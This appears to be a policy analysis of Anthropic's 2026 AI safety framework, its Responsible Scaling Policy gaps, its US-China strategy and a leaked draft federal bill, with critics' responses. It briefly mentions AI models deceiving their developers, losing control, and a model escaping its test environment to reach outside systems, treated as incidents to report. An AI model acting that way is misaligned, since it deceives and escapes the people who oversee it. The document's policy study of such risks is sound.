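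A third Roadmap goal was to give policymakers proposals by July 1. In May, Anthropic wrote that rules for the most advanced models might eventually have to resemble those for nuclear energy or finance. It published the proposals on June 10 with an essay by Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI was moving at "lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

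The first half would apply to a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic therefore wants governments to require tests for hacking, a risk for which Anthropic's own policy sets no threshold.

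Developers would have to test for these risks, publish the results, protect their models from theft, and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. It suggests several ways to do this, including one that would require an agency to go to court.

Anthropic proposed that developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to a government agency. The deadline comes from California's law, which Anthropic supported in 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and involved no stolen model, so OpenAI could probably have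 argued that it didn't have to report the break-in.

### Preparing society for attacks

The second half of the framework is about resilience, and only that half would help much against an open-weight model from abroad.

Anthropic proposes three layers of defense against biological threats. Prevention includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and vetting people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. For detection, it wants monitoring that can spot unknown pathogens as well as familiar ones. Preparedness includes stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against many viruses. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they would be worth having even if AI gave attackers little help.

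For software, Anthropic wants governments to fund their cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reported flaws and turn reports around in less than seven days. If agencies only passed on reports faster, open-source maintainers' backlogs would grow faster. The framework's proposals to pay for maintenance and to develop tools that write and test patches are therefore at least as important as the seven-day target.

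Anthropic also proposes a reserve of equipment, such as the relays that protect power lines, for electricity and water companies. Manufacturers can take a long time to deliver these parts, and an attack could destroy many at once. A reserve would shorten the recovery even where operators can't patch their systems quickly. The framework gives no cost for this or any other resilience measure, so a government can't use the framework to choose between measures.

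Finally, Anthropic asks for two-way channels for governments and AI developers to share intelligence about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies would get legal protection and an antitrust exemption for sharing it. For hacking, a government unit would combine AI companies' records of misuse with intelligence reports and data from investigated break-ins. The unit could supply information about what happened to victims, which Anthropic's own threat reports rarely include.

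### Where the six questions appear

| Question | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Safety Roadmap | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observing dual use* | Monitoring for jailbreaks | Automated investigations of cyberattacks by January 2027 | A government unit that tracks misuse of AI for hacking |
| *Pricing risk* | Nothing | Nothing | Fines that rise with revenue, but no insurance |
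| *Offense-defense balance* | Thresholds for biological weapons, none for hacking | Nothing | Government tests of models' hacking abilities |
| *Crisis planning* | Nothing | Nothing | Incident reports and threat-sharing channels, but no hotline |
| *Faster defense* | Advice to governments on new biological threats | Automated tests of biological safeguards | Faster patching, more capacity for reported flaws, spare equipment |
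| *Surveillance* | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the three documents covers military command either. The closest passage is the research threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which mentions weapons development as a field where rapid progress could upset the balance of power.

Where Anthropic's safety policy has a gap, the company has set no standard by which anyone can judge its performance. Mali's interception platform, for example, crosses none of the policy's thresholds, so a risk report could leave it out and still be complete. Anthropic has still acted on subjects the policy doesn't cover. It banned the accounts of the surveillance operators it caught, and it went to court over its limits on military use.

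The gaps on surveillance and military command also have a practical cause. Governments are the main users of both, so closing the gaps would mean asking governments to restrict themselves. That is harder than asking them to regulate AI companies, but the cases in Mali, China and Iran suggest it is at least as necessary.

Under the framework, a developer that follows the federal rules would get no immunity from lawsuits under state law. This is the framework's one useful provision for insurance, because developers that may have to pay for harm have a reason to buy insurance, and insurers then have a reason to ask how dangerous a model is. Anthropic doesn't make that connection or propose requiring anyone to buy insurance.

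### A lead over China and the missing hotline

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on May 14, a week after the agenda, describes two possible futures. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, China is only a few months behind, and its government uses AI for repression at home and hacking abroad. To bring about the first, Anthropic wants the United States to stop advanced chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to data centers in other countries, and prevent distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

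The paper discusses surveillance and military AI at length, but as reasons to stay ahead of China. It does not propose a hotline. Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and argues that the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

That argument is plausible for a treaty in which China would have to accept limits, since the side with the better models has more to offer or withhold. Anthropic also has a good point that companies in a close race will be tempted to skip safety tests. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give anything up. It is most useful in the second future, where both countries have powerful models and little time to work out whether an attack was deliberate.

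Events since May also count against waiting for a lead. Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel in September, when the US lead was only about four months by the US government's estimate. Fear of what the models could do was apparently enough for them to agree without a larger lead.

Pursuing a lead over China in AI could even make a hotline harder to use. Chinese officials already suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back, and a company that recommends both a lead and a hotline will have trouble persuading them otherwise. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being unjustifiably confident in its beliefs about China and unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

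### Can an in-house institute judge its owner?

The best argument that the Institute can't evaluate Anthropic independently comes from Anthropic's own rules. Under the June framework, an evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer it examines. The Responsible Scaling Policy also bars anyone above the reviewers in their organization from having such an interest. The Institute's researchers would fail both tests because they are Anthropic employees, and so would Clark, who has a large stake in the company.

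Anthropic doesn't present the Institute as an independent evaluator. The Institute's conflict of interest matters most when it decides which facts to publish or whether a finding should have stopped a release. Amodei has written that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

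Outside review would be a better check on the Institute than any promise it makes to be independent. Since April, the Trust has been able to order an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. No similar rule covers the Institute's research. Anthropic has promised to bring in evaluators to work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such work. If these evaluators could see the Institute's unpublished findings, they could tell the public whether it was withholding bad news.

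### Does Anthropic race while it warns?

In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its warnings. They included deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker promise to pause, and a comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place."

In a long reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei called the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the comment about second place.

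His main defense was what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the others. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make one generally available until June. Its biological classifiers drive away scientists, and competitors use this to win their business. It refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, even when they operate through other countries.

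These costs show that Anthropic is sincere, and the delay of Mythos is hard to explain as a sales tactic, but sincerity isn't quite what Calvin questioned. The race to the top works only if competitors copy the costly measures, and Amodei said that, as far as he knew, no other frontier company had adopted Anthropic's restriction on Chinese-controlled customers. The strategy also gives Anthropic a reason to approve almost any investment that keeps it at the frontier, so critics can fairly ask what result would convince the company that the strategy had failed.

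### The draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, and the law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

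Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members already before Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) pointed out that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count.

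Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, but this is only partly true. The draft's requirement for a court's approval was consistent with the framework, which allowed for it. In June, however, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only if it passed rules at least as strong as the toughest in the framework. California's law uses 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that developers must assess and report, whereas the draft used these figures to decide when the government may stop a model and added that the risk must be imminent. By the time a court can see that a biological weapon is imminent, blocking the model may no longer help.

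Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI defended the draft as "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, though he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* also quotes him as saying that the emergency powers Anthropic had weakened were the ones that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had good reason to worry about such abuse after its dispute with the Pentagon, but limiting those powers would also protect its sales, and the bill's text can't show which motive mattered more.

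Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement. Zvi quotes and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company would make it clearer that states keep an important role, and that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He also said the draft improved on the June framework by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and by requiring developers to report a model that broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. The reporting requirement would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. On October 20, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would revise the draft.

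Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which reverses the most disputed part of the draft. He also proposes risk assessments before companies train advanced models, compulsory outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on new abilities when safety measures fall behind. He would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

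Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down wasn't enough. In the essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.
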